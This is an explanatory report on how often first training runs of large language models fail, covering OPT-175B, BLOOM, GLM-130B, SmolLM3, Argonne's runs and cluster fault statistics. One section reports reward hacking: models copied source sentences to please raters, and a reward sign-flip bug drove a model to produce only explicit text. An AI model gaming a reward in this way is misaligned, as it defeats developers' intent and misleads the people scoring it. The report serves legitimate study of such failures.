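# How often a first attempt to train a highly capable AI system fails, and in what ways

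## What counts as a first attempt and as a failure

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by repeatedly running it on data, measuring its errors, and changing the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. For the biggest models, a single training run uses thousands of specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months, and a developer typically launches a run of that size once or a few times. It therefore matters how often the first attempt fails, and in what way. A failed run can produce a weak model, no working model, or a capable model that does things its developers never intended.

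Nobody appears to have published a count of first attempts and their outcomes. The available evidence comes from training logs, hardware records, experiments and news reports. "Failure" refers to quite different events in these sources, so a failure rate that is accurate for one kind of event can be far too high or too low for another.

### How developers make a large model

In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024) study two computing clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They divide the development of a large language model into five stages: data preparation, pretraining, alignment, evaluation and deployment. Pretraining took 69.5% of the GPU time on the older cluster and 94% on the newer one.

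During pretraining the model works through an enormous body of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and at each point assigns probabilities to what might come next. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a language model it measures how badly those predictions went:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and real losses are well above that. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, shows a model of 2 billion parameters that finished with a loss of 2.03 after 154,391 steps. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the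 correct tokens was about 13%.

Developers can forecast the loss. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, with only slight departures over the range tested. But the forecast covers only prediction error, so a model can reach its target loss and still be useless for a given job, or even harmful.

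Post-training comes next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) uses the term for any training outside pretraining, and describes six rounds of it. In each round, people compared pairs of answers. The team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their preferences, and fine-tuned the main model on good answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a reward model or a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

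Throughout all this, the team saves checkpoints, which let it stop a run and resume where it left off. A checkpoint holds the parameters and, according to Foreman, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that computes each update, whose records take up about twice as much space as the model), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each point), the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. For a 20-billion-parameter model, the file is 232 gigabytes.

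### Why full-scale runs are hard to repeat

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. A rough formula for the computing that such a model needs is six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

Training the largest GPT-3 model would take almost ten years on a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions for the same paper, and by their figures the largest took about seven times as much computing as all the others combined. The team could have repeated any of the smaller runs, but had to accept the result of the largest.

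The team did have a reason to want to redo the training run. Before training, they tried to delete from the data any passage that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, so that the model could not score well by remembering the answers. Their program looked for 13-word stretches shared by a test and a training document, then cut out the match and 200 characters on either side. A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books. The team learned this only when they later analyzed the overlaps, and they write that by then retraining was infeasible because of its cost.

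Instead of retraining GPT-3, OpenAI measured how much the test questions in its training data had affected its scores. It compared the model's score on each full test with its score on a clean version that left out the suspect questions. A quarter of the tests had potential contamination above 50%, though in most cases the score barely changed. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" marks two results with an asterisk and omits several tests because the training data contained nearly all of their text.

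Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a cheaper run, in which the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. The team threw away the first trillion tokens of work and started again. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary, the model was doing worse than expected, and the team traced this to a bug in the code that split each layer across several GPUs. Every GPU started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. By the formula above, the discarded work took about 6% of the computing used for GPT-3.

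These two cases suggest that any count of restarts may be biased, because whether a team restarts depends on the cost of restarting as well as the severity of the defect. Other things equal, the most expensive runs should have fewer restarts and more defects that the developer keeps.

### What counts as a first attempt, and how to sort the result

In this report, a first attempt is the first run that a team launches to produce a final model at a scale or with a design it has not trained before. The run includes every restart from a checkpoint, but not the small trials that come beforehand, such as a few hundred steps to find a workable learning rate. If the team scraps the run and starts over from scratch, the new run is a second attempt.

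"First" means first for that team. Hugging Face advises newcomers to start from a proven design, and notes that Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3. A first attempt of that kind benefits from what others learned from their failures, so it should probably go better than one that uses an untried design.

The result then falls under one of four headings:

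1. Completed as launched. The run reaches its planned end, and after any stops it resumes unchanged.
2. Completed after rollbacks or changes. The run reaches its end, but only after the team went back to an earlier checkpoint to escape a bad stretch of training, or altered the settings, code or data to rescue it.
3. Abandoned and restarted. The team discards the parameters and begins again. Runs that a team abandons for good belong here too.
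4. Completed but not used. The run finishes, and the developer neither releases the model nor builds on it. This heading takes precedence over the first two.

Changes made to improve a model don't count as a "rescue". Meta's team adjusted the data mix several times for this reason while training Llama 3's largest model, but never had to intervene against a divergence (a rise in the loss that does not reverse without help), so the run counts as "completed as launched". GPT-3's run does too, despite its bug. SmolLM3's first run counts as "abandoned and restarted", even though the company eventually got its model.

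Some cases are hard to classify. Foreman's group tried training an 80-billion-parameter model with three different optimizers, and the numbers inside it overflowed at steps 5, 9 and 14. The longest trial alone used about 6,100 node-hours (one node is one multi-GPU machine). The trials could count as three failed runs, one failed first attempt, or a test that served its purpose. Foreman describes them as part of a search for a learning rate, but he also lists the 80B model among his production runs with the status "optimizer cliff", his name for this sudden overflow. Counting them as one failed first attempt, abandoned for now, seems fairest, though counting by launches would give three failures.

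### Three forms of failure

The headings above describe what happened to the run. Separately, the resulting model can fail in three ways.

An incompetent outcome is a run that finishes but produces a model much less capable than its developers intended. For example, a company might use ten times as much compute as it did for its last model and get one that scores hardly any higher. In a broken outcome, the run diverges, the team cannot complete it, or a bug corrupts it, so the model does not work as designed. Argonne's 80B model is an example. A capable but misaligned outcome is a capable model that pursues goals or takes actions its developers did not intend.

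*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models on human judgements, gives a small, harmless example of that last form. The researchers used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to write summaries. The models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on one set of online posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The people judging the output had been told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying, and they preferred the copied summaries to ones that humans had written. Earning a high score in this way, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that when training pushes harder against a fixed reward model, beyond a certain point people like the output less as its score rises.

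The three forms overlap. SmolLM3's seed bug was a broken run that looked like a weak one. Another overlap occurred in the 2019 experiment, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever people rated worst. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and the model still wrote fluently. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and found out once the run had finished.

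That run was surely both broken and misaligned, since an ordinary programming error produced a competent model with its aim reversed. Bugs therefore don't always produce useless models.

Bad training data can also invert a scoring system, even without a coding error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer in each pair labeled as the better one. The model's preferences then inverted in seven other areas as well. The experiment shows that a small amount of bad data can be enough, but because the researchers did this on purpose, it doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

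### Three rates that people confuse

Interruptions per day, the share of launched runs that are abandoned, and the share of projects that fail are different measures of failure, and they can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model.

Interruptions are the easiest problems to count and the least alarming. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that training on many GPUs runs in lockstep, so when one part hangs, they all sit idle. Foreman calculates that if one machine breaks down about once a year, a job that needs 16,000 of them will stop about 44 times a day. Llama 3's largest model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days and was still trained successfully.

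It could do so because an interruption costs time and leaves the model alone. The run reloads its last checkpoint and loses only the work since then. Suppose a team saves every τ seconds, each save halts training for C seconds, a restart takes R seconds, and something fails every M seconds on average. The share of time lost is then roughly

C/τ + (τ/2 + R)/M,

because a failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. The best interval is about √(2CM). Foreman's measurements for the 20B model put C at 23.6 seconds and R at about a minute. With a failure every three hours, the team should save every 12 minutes or so, and would lose about 7% of its time. Over 54 days that comes to more than 400 interruptions and a delay of about four days. Slower restarts raise the bill (at ten minutes each, the loss is about 12%), but they do not ruin the model.

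First attempts may well be interrupted more often than later ones, since a new model is often trained on new machines. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models trained on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service. The report attributes extra hardware faults to this, and someone had to resubmit the job by hand after each one. The 2B and 7B models still completed their 36 and 49 days of effective training.

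A loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss, can happen while the hardware is working perfectly. This makes it different from a hardware failure, though both can appear in a log as a restart from a checkpoint. If the training itself caused the spike, a run restarted from a checkpoint may hit the same spike again, so the team has to change something first.

The failure rate of cluster jobs is also a poor measure of how often training fails, because a job is anything that someone submits to the cluster. Hu and colleagues report that about 40% of jobs on their clusters failed, but the median job lasted two minutes, and on the newer cluster 92.9% of jobs were evaluations and only 3.2% were pretraining. The two most common errors were programming slips and missing script files, and half of each kind occurred within 30 seconds of launch. One long pretraining run can also show up as dozens of jobs,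 one for each restart. Some jobs end for reasons that have little to do with failure. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how training jobs start up, mentions jobs that a team stops because a more urgent one needs the machines.

The share of launched training runs that are abandoned comes closest to what most people mean by the failure rate of training. It is also the rate with the least data, because companies have little reason to announce that they scrapped a run.

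A project can fail without any failed run. The Hugging Face team thinks that many failed training projects had no problem with settings or code. In such a project, someone had access to a cluster for three months and trained a model because they could, and half a year later it sat unused because nobody had needed it. This is a judgement from experience, without numbers, but it shows why a project's failure is poor evidence that training is technically hard. A project can also succeed even though its first run failed, as SmolLM3 did.

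How worrying these rates are depends on the kind of failure. Developers who end up with a weak or broken model can absorb the cost and try again, but a capable misaligned model may do harm before they can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes roughly this distinction between benign and malignant failures.

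## Training logs of first large runs

A few teams have published logs of their first very large runs, in which engineers recorded each crash, restart and change of settings. These logs are the closest thing to direct evidence of how often teams abandon a first attempt. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), part of a handbook by the engineer Stas Bekman, lists the public logbooks he knew of in February 2024, with six entries from five groups.

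Papers and talks describe a few more runs in enough detail to classify. Together with the logs, they cover ten first attempts, four of which the teams abandoned. Several could fit a different category, so the individual histories matter more than the total.

### OPT-175B, run by run

In autumn 2021 Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months to train a model the size of GPT-3. The new model, OPT-175B, was about 13 times as large as the largest dense model Meta had released until then, which had 13 billion parameters (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Meta also had a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but it used only a fraction of them on any one token. The team expected to need 33 days of continuous training, which left about two months to find good settings.

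Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has described the runs in public at least twice. Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, gives unofficial minutes of her talk at a machine-learning workshop in December 2022, and Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, announced another at Stanford in March 2023. In her numbering, runs 1 to 10 took up October 2021. The team began with settings from colleagues' earlier models and moved towards the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3, often making a change and then undoing it. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes on the team's 114-page logbook, points out that some of this work was worthless because of a bug in the code that split each layer across several GPUs. The team noticed the bug during run 3 and had fixed it by run 6.

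The training data also contained stray escape characters, and the model was lowering its loss by learning where they appeared. Test runs on a smaller model revealed such problems before the full run started.

Run 11, in early November, was the first that the team meant to complete. It became unstable within a few hundred steps. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so the team cut it to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. They also lowered the gradient clipping threshold, which limits how much any one batch of data can change the parameters, from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1.0. Skipping the batches that produced the largest gradients didn't help. By the tenth restart they had rearranged a calculation to keep its intermediate values small and replaced one of the model's basic functions, whose formula cubes its input, with a simpler one. Training then continued, but the engineers gave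 up on the run because they couldn't tell whether the model was learning anything and had no good evidence that these settings would work.

Run 12 began in mid-November. The team copied the settings of GPT-3 and of Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, as closely as it could. It also removed some extra layers and changed how it drew the initial parameters, so the model started from scratch. Under the sorting rule, the ten October runs count as trials, run 11 is the first attempt, classified as "abandoned and restarted", and run 12 is the second attempt.

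The second attempt was not smooth either. Zhang's account of its restarts falls into four stretches:

| Restarts | Main trouble | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| 12.01 to 12.15 | Lost GPUs, software errors, hung jobs | Replaced machines and resumed |
| 12.16 to 12.34 | Instability, with more hardware faults | Lowered the clipping cap to 0.3 and reset the loss scaling |
| 12.35 to 12.41 | Instability | Tried a different optimizer, then went back |
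| 12.42 to 12.53 | Instability | Restarted repeatedly, mostly at lower learning rates |

Loss scaling is a way to cope with number formats that have a narrow range. The team did most of its arithmetic in float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is about 65,500. In float16, 250 × 250 = 62,500 fits, but 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows to infinity. Very small numbers round to zero, and many gradients are very small. So the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. It lowers the factor when something overflows and raises it when nothing has overflowed for a while.

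When OPT-175B diverged, this factor tended to fall sharply towards zero while the numbers in the model's last layer grew. Zhang and colleagues therefore restarted from checkpoints at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the numbers in the last layer would shrink, and they used a lower learning rate. Over the last dozen or so restarts they reduced the maximum learning rate from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, with one increase on the way. The optimizer experiment was less useful. For six restarts the team tried to imitate a simpler optimizer by changing the settings of the existing one, and then found that one setting had never taken effect. When they switched to the simpler optimizer itself, progress soon stalled.

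Training finished after about 143,000 steps. It took about two months, but should have taken 33 days. The released model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the standard tests and did worse on three.

People often cite this run for its "at least 35 manual restarts". Hardware failures caused those restarts, and the paper estimates that they also caused more than 70 automatic ones. All of these restarts happened within a single run, so they don't measure how many runs the team abandoned, which was one.

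The number probably stayed at one because Meta wanted results by the end of the year and a fresh start needed 33 days, so another complete run would no longer fit after 28 November. A restart would also have been expensive. The logbook, as quoted in the *Infrastructure and platforms for training* notes, put the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour, or about $2 million for 33 days. After that date, repairing the existing run was the only sensible choice, however bad it looked.

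### BLOOM and GLM-130B: failure in trials

BLOOM came from BigScience, an open research workshop that Hugging Face helped to lead. After training a 13B-parameter baseline, the team spent several months of 2021 trying to train a 104B model with unusually wide layers, but the loss kept diverging. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the effort "a complete failure". *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper, reports that adjusting the optimizer, the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and the gradient clipping did not help.

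The 176B model then trained from March to July 2022 with hardly any trouble. It had one loss spike and quickly recovered. One or two GPUs failed each week, and a software deadlock and a shortage of disk space caused stoppages of five to ten hours.

Several things changed between the two models, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the improvement. The older GPUs had forced the team to use float16. The new ones supported bfloat16, which also takes 16 bits but covers a far wider range of values with less precision. *BLOOM* attributes most of the improvement to this switch. The team also added a normalisation layer near the model's input, even though its tests suggested that the layer made the model somewhat worse at unfamiliar tasks. It also made the initial parameters smaller, which *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, another chapter of Bekman's handbook, describes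 as one of the crucial changes.

BigScience's 104B model used months of computing and never worked, but this report counts it as a very large trial rather than a failed first attempt. BigScience described its purpose as "to learn how to deal with training instabilities" and did not intend it to be the final model. The report therefore lists BLOOM's first attempt under "completed as launched". That classification leaves out much of the project's computing. The project estimates that the final run accounted for only about 37% of its computing emissions, with intermediate models and evaluation making up most of the rest.

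Two later accounts of other models, the GLM-130B paper and a 2026 talk from Argonne, list BLOOM-176B among the runs with frequent loss spikes, but the BLOOM paper reports only one. Perhaps people have confused the final run with the 104B trials that preceded it.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Tsinghua University team trained a Chinese and English model, and reports more than 30 failed trials at around 100 billion parameters. The team tried several ways of normalising the values inside the model, and all but one left it unstable. The gradients usually grew suddenly a few steps before a collapse, and the jump tended to start in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. The team addressed this by scaling that layer's gradients down to a tenth of their normal size.

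The final run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022 and covered 400 billion tokens. The loss diverged three times in its later stages, and each time the team recovered the run by further weakening the embedding layer's updates. The run therefore counts as "completed after rollbacks or changes". Here too the team could hardly have restarted, because it had the cluster for 60 days and used 59.

GLM-130B is also evidence that float16 was not to blame for everything, since the team used it throughout and finished. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, used bfloat16 and still had loss spikes. According to Teague's minutes of a talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training, the spikes seemed to occur with particular batches of data. Google's team resumed training from a point before each spike and skipped a few batches. Bfloat16 probably helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for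 a run to succeed.

### Restarts with a healthy-looking loss

In the 2021 and 2022 runs, the loss usually showed that something was wrong. The causes of more recent restarts have been harder to notice. SmolLM3's random-seed bug, for example, showed up as lower-than-expected scores while training continued normally.

*Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Argonne National Laboratory. The laboratory had trained a 2B model with older software and then moved to a new framework for further 2B runs and a 20B model. The loss curves looked reasonable, but the models stayed at about 27% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, which is roughly what guessing would give. One run went on like this for more than 17,000 steps.

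The cause was rounding, because the new setup kept the main copy of the parameters in bfloat16. Each normalisation layer has parameters that start at exactly 1, where bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart. A typical update was about 0.000016, so adding it to 1 and rounding gave 1 again, and these parameters never changed. Most other parameters start much nearer zero, where bfloat16 values are closer together, so they trained as usual and the loss kept falling.

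The team fixed this by keeping the main copy in a 32-bit format. In the first version of the 20B model, the ARC-Easy score had been flat for 2,500 steps. In the second, it rose from 27% to 44% by step 800. The second version ran on twice as many machines, so the steps may not be equivalent, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The second version's score began at the level of guessing, which suggests that the team restarted training from scratch. The first attempt at 20B therefore counts as abandoned and restarted.

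The same team found a bug in how its software logged the loss. The team's models choose among 256,128 possible tokens, so an untrained model that gives them all equal probability should have a loss of ln(256,128), or about 12.45. After a framework update, the log showed 1.07. The software was reporting about a twelfth of the true loss, though the gradients and weight updates were correct. Someone who later read the log without knowing the vocabulary size could have mistaken this for an impressive run.

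### The count

The table covers the ten first attempts documented in enough detail to classify. "B" stands for billions of parameters, and the fourth column gives the team's largest earlier comparable model.

| Model and team | Date | Scale | Earlier largest | Abandoned first attempt | Main trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | 2020 | 175B | 1.5B | None reported | Data-filter bug, left in place | Completed as launched |
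| OPT-175B, Meta | 2021–22 | 175B | 13B | Run 11 | Instability | Abandoned and restarted |
| PaLM, Google | 2022 | 540B | 62B of the same design | None reported | Loss spikes | Completed after rollbacks |
| BLOOM, BigScience | 2022 | 176B | 13B, apart from the 104B trials | None | One loss spike | Completed as launched |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua | 2022 | 130B | About 10B | None, after 30 failed trials | Three late divergences | Completed after changes |
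| Llama 3, Meta | 2024 | 405B | 70B | None reported | Hardware faults | Completed as launched |
| Salamandra, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 2024 | 7B | 2B | None reported | Hardware faults | Completed as launched |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 2025 | 3B | 1.7B | First trillion tokens | Random-seed bug | Abandoned and restarted |
| 20B model, Argonne | 2026 | 20B | 2B | First version | Rounding bug | Abandoned and restarted |
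| 80B model, Argonne | 2026 | 80B | 20B | Three trials, counted as one attempt | Overflow | Abandoned for now |

Four of the ten first attempts finished as launched, two finished after rollbacks or changes, and the teams abandoned the other four.

With ten cases, that figure is very uncertain. Suppose that teams had abandoned five out of ten. The obvious estimate would be 50%, but if the true chance were only 30%, five or more abandonments would still turn up about 15% of the time. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

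(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For five out of ten it runs from 24% to 76%. For the four out of ten in the table, it runs from 17% to 69%. Getting the margin down to ten percentage points either way would take about 90 cases, which is many times more than anyone has documented.

The 17% to 69% interval also assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random. They are neither, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. For example, Meta's team copied GPT-3's settings for OPT-175B's second attempt, and two of the four abandoned runs come from one laboratory, on the same machine.

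All four abandoned runs were broken outcomes, either unstable or damaged by a bug. This is mostly because the logs cover pretraining, where engineers watch the loss and a few test scores. A model that later pursued the wrong goals could have a pretraining log with no sign of a problem. The 40% is therefore a rate of technical failure and gives almost no information about misaligned outcomes.

Teams that abandoned a run also rarely gave up on the project. Meta and Hugging Face both got a finished model from their second attempts, and Argonne's second 20B run was at least learning. The teams that started over did so fairly early. Hugging Face discarded about an eleventh as many tokens as it used for the final model, and Meta dropped run 11 within weeks. When problems appeared later, as with GLM-130B's three divergences, teams repaired the run. The share of runs abandoned may therefore depend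 as much on when faults appear as on how many there are.

### How much the number depends on the choices behind it

The share of first attempts that teams abandoned could be 60% or 22%, depending on where a trial ends and a first attempt begins. If BigScience's 104B model and the failed GLM-130B trials count as first attempts, teams abandoned six out of ten, with an interval of 31% to 83%. A more lenient reader could exclude Argonne's 80B trials as a search for settings and treat OPT-175B's run 11 as another false start. That leaves two abandoned out of nine, with an interval of 6% to 55%.

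I think this is the deepest problem with the count.

Teams that can afford large trials have their failures there instead of in the first attempt, so they may abandon few first attempts even if a lot of their training fails.

Adding four more runs changes the share abandoned less. The appendix to the BloombergGPT paper describes versions of the 50B finance model that the team abandoned before completing one. Marin, an open model-development project, finished a 32B model after changing its design partway through to stop loss spikes. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks for DeepSeek-V3, and Moonshot AI reports no loss spikes for Kimi K2. Including these four, five of 14 runs were abandoned, or 36%, with an interval of 16% to 61%.

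Selection is harder to correct, because it can make failures look either more or less common than they are. Teams have a reason to write about a dramatic run, and readers have a reason to want the story. ML Engineering recommends logbooks as a source on dealing with instabilities, which a run without any can't illustrate. But teams mostly write about models that they release, and a company that scrapped its first attempt and cancelled the project would probably publish nothing. No run in the table finished and then went unused, although Hugging Face's engineers believe that this happens often.

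A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If abandoned first attempts are r times as likely to become public as completed ones, then

true odds of abandonment = observed odds / r.

The observed odds that a run was abandoned are 4 to 6. If abandoned runs are half as likely as other runs to become public, the true abandonment rate is about 57%. If they are twice as likely, it is 25%. Nobody knows whether abandoned runs are more or less likely than others to become public, or by how much.

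The people who publish logs are also a small and unusual group. Most of those on Bekman's list come from open research projects. They include his own project, BigScience, where he made 680 of the 1,100 code contributions recorded in the repository. The list has no logs for Falcon-180B, a large model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, or for any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Even open projects choose what to show. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, for example, is an index generated by a script and then curated by hand.

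### Whether later runs go better

These runs give little evidence that first attempts have become more likely to fail. Teams abandoned one of the five first attempts from 2020 to 2022 and three of the five from 2024 to 2026. If the four abandonments were spread at random among the ten runs, at least three would fall in the later group about a quarter of the time. With the four extra runs included, the shares are two out of six and three out of eight, which is practically no difference.

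The later group also differs in kind from the earlier one. Two of its three abandoned runs used Intel GPUs and software the laboratory had just adopted, and the third was a 3B model that took little compute to restart. Meta's 405B model, far larger than any of these, trained without diverging.

Comparisons within one team are more informative, since the same people report both runs. BigScience went from a 104B model that never worked to a 176B model with one loss spike. Hu and colleagues describe a similar change on the Shanghai clusters, where a 123B model trained more steadily than the 104B model of a month before, partly because the team saved checkpoints more often. The improvement there was that the team lost less work to interruptions. Both teams had learned from the earlier run, so these cases show that a second try at a given scale goes better, but they are weaker evidence that first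 tries have improved.

The causes of failure have changed more clearly than the rate. Float16 instability took up most of the effort behind OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B. It is largely absent from the later records, whose teams could start with bfloat16, published settings and other people's logs. That looks like progress for familiar designs, but Argonne's 80B model still overflowed in bfloat16 with two of the optimizers the team tried. Foreman and colleagues list as an open question whether the number format or the optimizers are at fault.

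The DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reports of clean runs are consistent with this pattern, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because each describes the run that produced the released model. A developer can truthfully report a final run without rollbacks even after failed trials or an abandoned first attempt, just as Meta could have described run 12 without mentioning run 11. The later records therefore support the view that teams have become better at preventing divergence, but they don't show that teams now abandon fewer first attempts.

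## Failure records from computing clusters

The training logs cover only a handful of runs. Companies that operate large clusters have far longer lists of failures, because their software records every job that stops. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents in three months, across 778,135 language-model training jobs. Records like this are good evidence of how often a run stops and how much time it loses.

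### Why one faulty chip stops the whole run

In one stage of training, Meta divided Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs into 128 groups of 128. Each group ran the full model on its own share of the data, with different GPUs handling different parts of the calculation. At every step, the software averaged the gradients from all the groups,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₂₈) / 128,

and every group applied the same update. If one GPU fails, its group can't finish its gradient, the software can't complete the average, and the other 16,383 GPUs wait.

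Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that such a run can't continue with 127 groups because the communication software usually needs a complete list of members when it starts and can't change it later. Every process therefore has to stop, reconnect and load the last checkpoint.

Redoing lost work is often a small part of the delay after a failure. *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) breaks down a typical recovery on 256 GPUs at Alibaba Cloud. The job could hang for 30 minutes before the software timed out waiting for missing data. Resubmitting the job took 9 minutes, setting up the software took 14, and redoing the work since the last checkpoint took 15, for a total of 68 minutes. More frequent checkpoints could have saved at most the 15 minutes of repeated work.

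Automation shortens the other interruptions. Llama 3's run spent over 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes on average to each of its 466 interruptions, and engineers had to do much by hand only three times. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready to replace faulty ones, and its system can save a checkpoint after every step while adding less than 0.9% to the running time. A three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training.

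A restart doesn't help if the fault is still there. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. The cluster's software made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 episodes, and only four episodes ended in success. He and colleagues estimate that a plain restart is enough for 73% of errors, while *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites 22.7% for 19 large jobs at ByteDance.

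### What each record counts

Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance or configuration changes, and the other 419 were unexpected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 58.7% to GPUs in particular. The GPU figure looks too low, because the paper's table lists the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 when they are 35.3%. Correcting this raises the GPU share to 64%.

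He and colleagues report that among the 5% of tasks on Alibaba Cloud that used the most resources, 43.4% ended abnormally. Some of these tasks may only have been interrupted and later resumed. Llama 3's training run produced its model, but if Meta's system had logged each restart as a new job, the 54 days would appear as 467 jobs, 419 of which (90%) ended abnormally. Nobody can calculate the share of models that were never finished from the 43.4% without knowing how many of Alibaba's tasks later resumed.

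*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 428 failure reports that users of a commercial cloud platform submitted between May 2023 and April 2024. The jobs used 941 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) on average. In 74.1% of the reports, the problem arose after iterative training had begun (57.5% were crashes, and 16.6% were jobs that hung, slowed down or otherwise behaved abnormally). Another 21.3% of the failures came at launch. Launching usually takes up a tiny part of a long job, so the risk of failure per hour is probably much higher at launch than during training. The sample contains only failures, mostly ones that users had tried and failed to fix themselves, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how likely a job is to fail.

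ByteDance's figures work out to about seven incidents per 100 jobs. That average mixes small jobs with large ones, such as a 1,000-GPU job that ran for ten days in 28 separate stretches. In 17.3% of the incidents, engineers stopped the job on purpose to change the code or data.

An error message may not show whether hardware was at fault. In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 illegal memory access errors, which occur when a program tries to use memory it shouldn't. User code caused 41 and infrastructure caused 21.

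Counts of interruptions also leave out hardware that slows down without failing. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had at least one slow component. These jobs took about 35% longer on average.

### Scaling up to 100,000 GPUs

Llama 3's record allows a simple estimate for larger clusters. If all 16,384 GPUs ran for the full 54 days, the run used

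16,384 × 54 × 24 ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours,

or about 50,700 GPU-hours per unexpected interruption. At that rate, a single GPU would stop a run about once in 5.8 years. With 100,000 GPUs, the average gap between interruptions would be 50,700 / 100,000 hours, or about 30 minutes. (For Llama 3 it was 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours for hardware failures, which is the figure one gets by including software faults and planned stops.)

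This estimate assumes that interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. That is roughly plausible for chips and cables but less so for software bugs, which caused 54 of the 419 interruptions and might interrupt a small cluster as often as a large one. The estimate also assumes that every GPU was in use throughout. Meta used "up to" 16,384 GPUs and trained on 8,192 for part of the run, so the number of GPU-hours may be lower and the time between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs shorter than 30 minutes.

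GPU models also differ in reliability. *Leto* cites a study in which newer H100 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as older A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which may explain most of the difference.

Faults also tend to cluster in a few bad machines. On the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, although some exclusions were precautions. Operators can therefore lengthen the average gap between faults a good deal by finding and removing a few machines, though clustering itself doesn't change that average.

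Other records give quite different answers when scaled up in the same way:

| Record | GPUs | Interruptions or failures | GPU-hours per event | Implied gap at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
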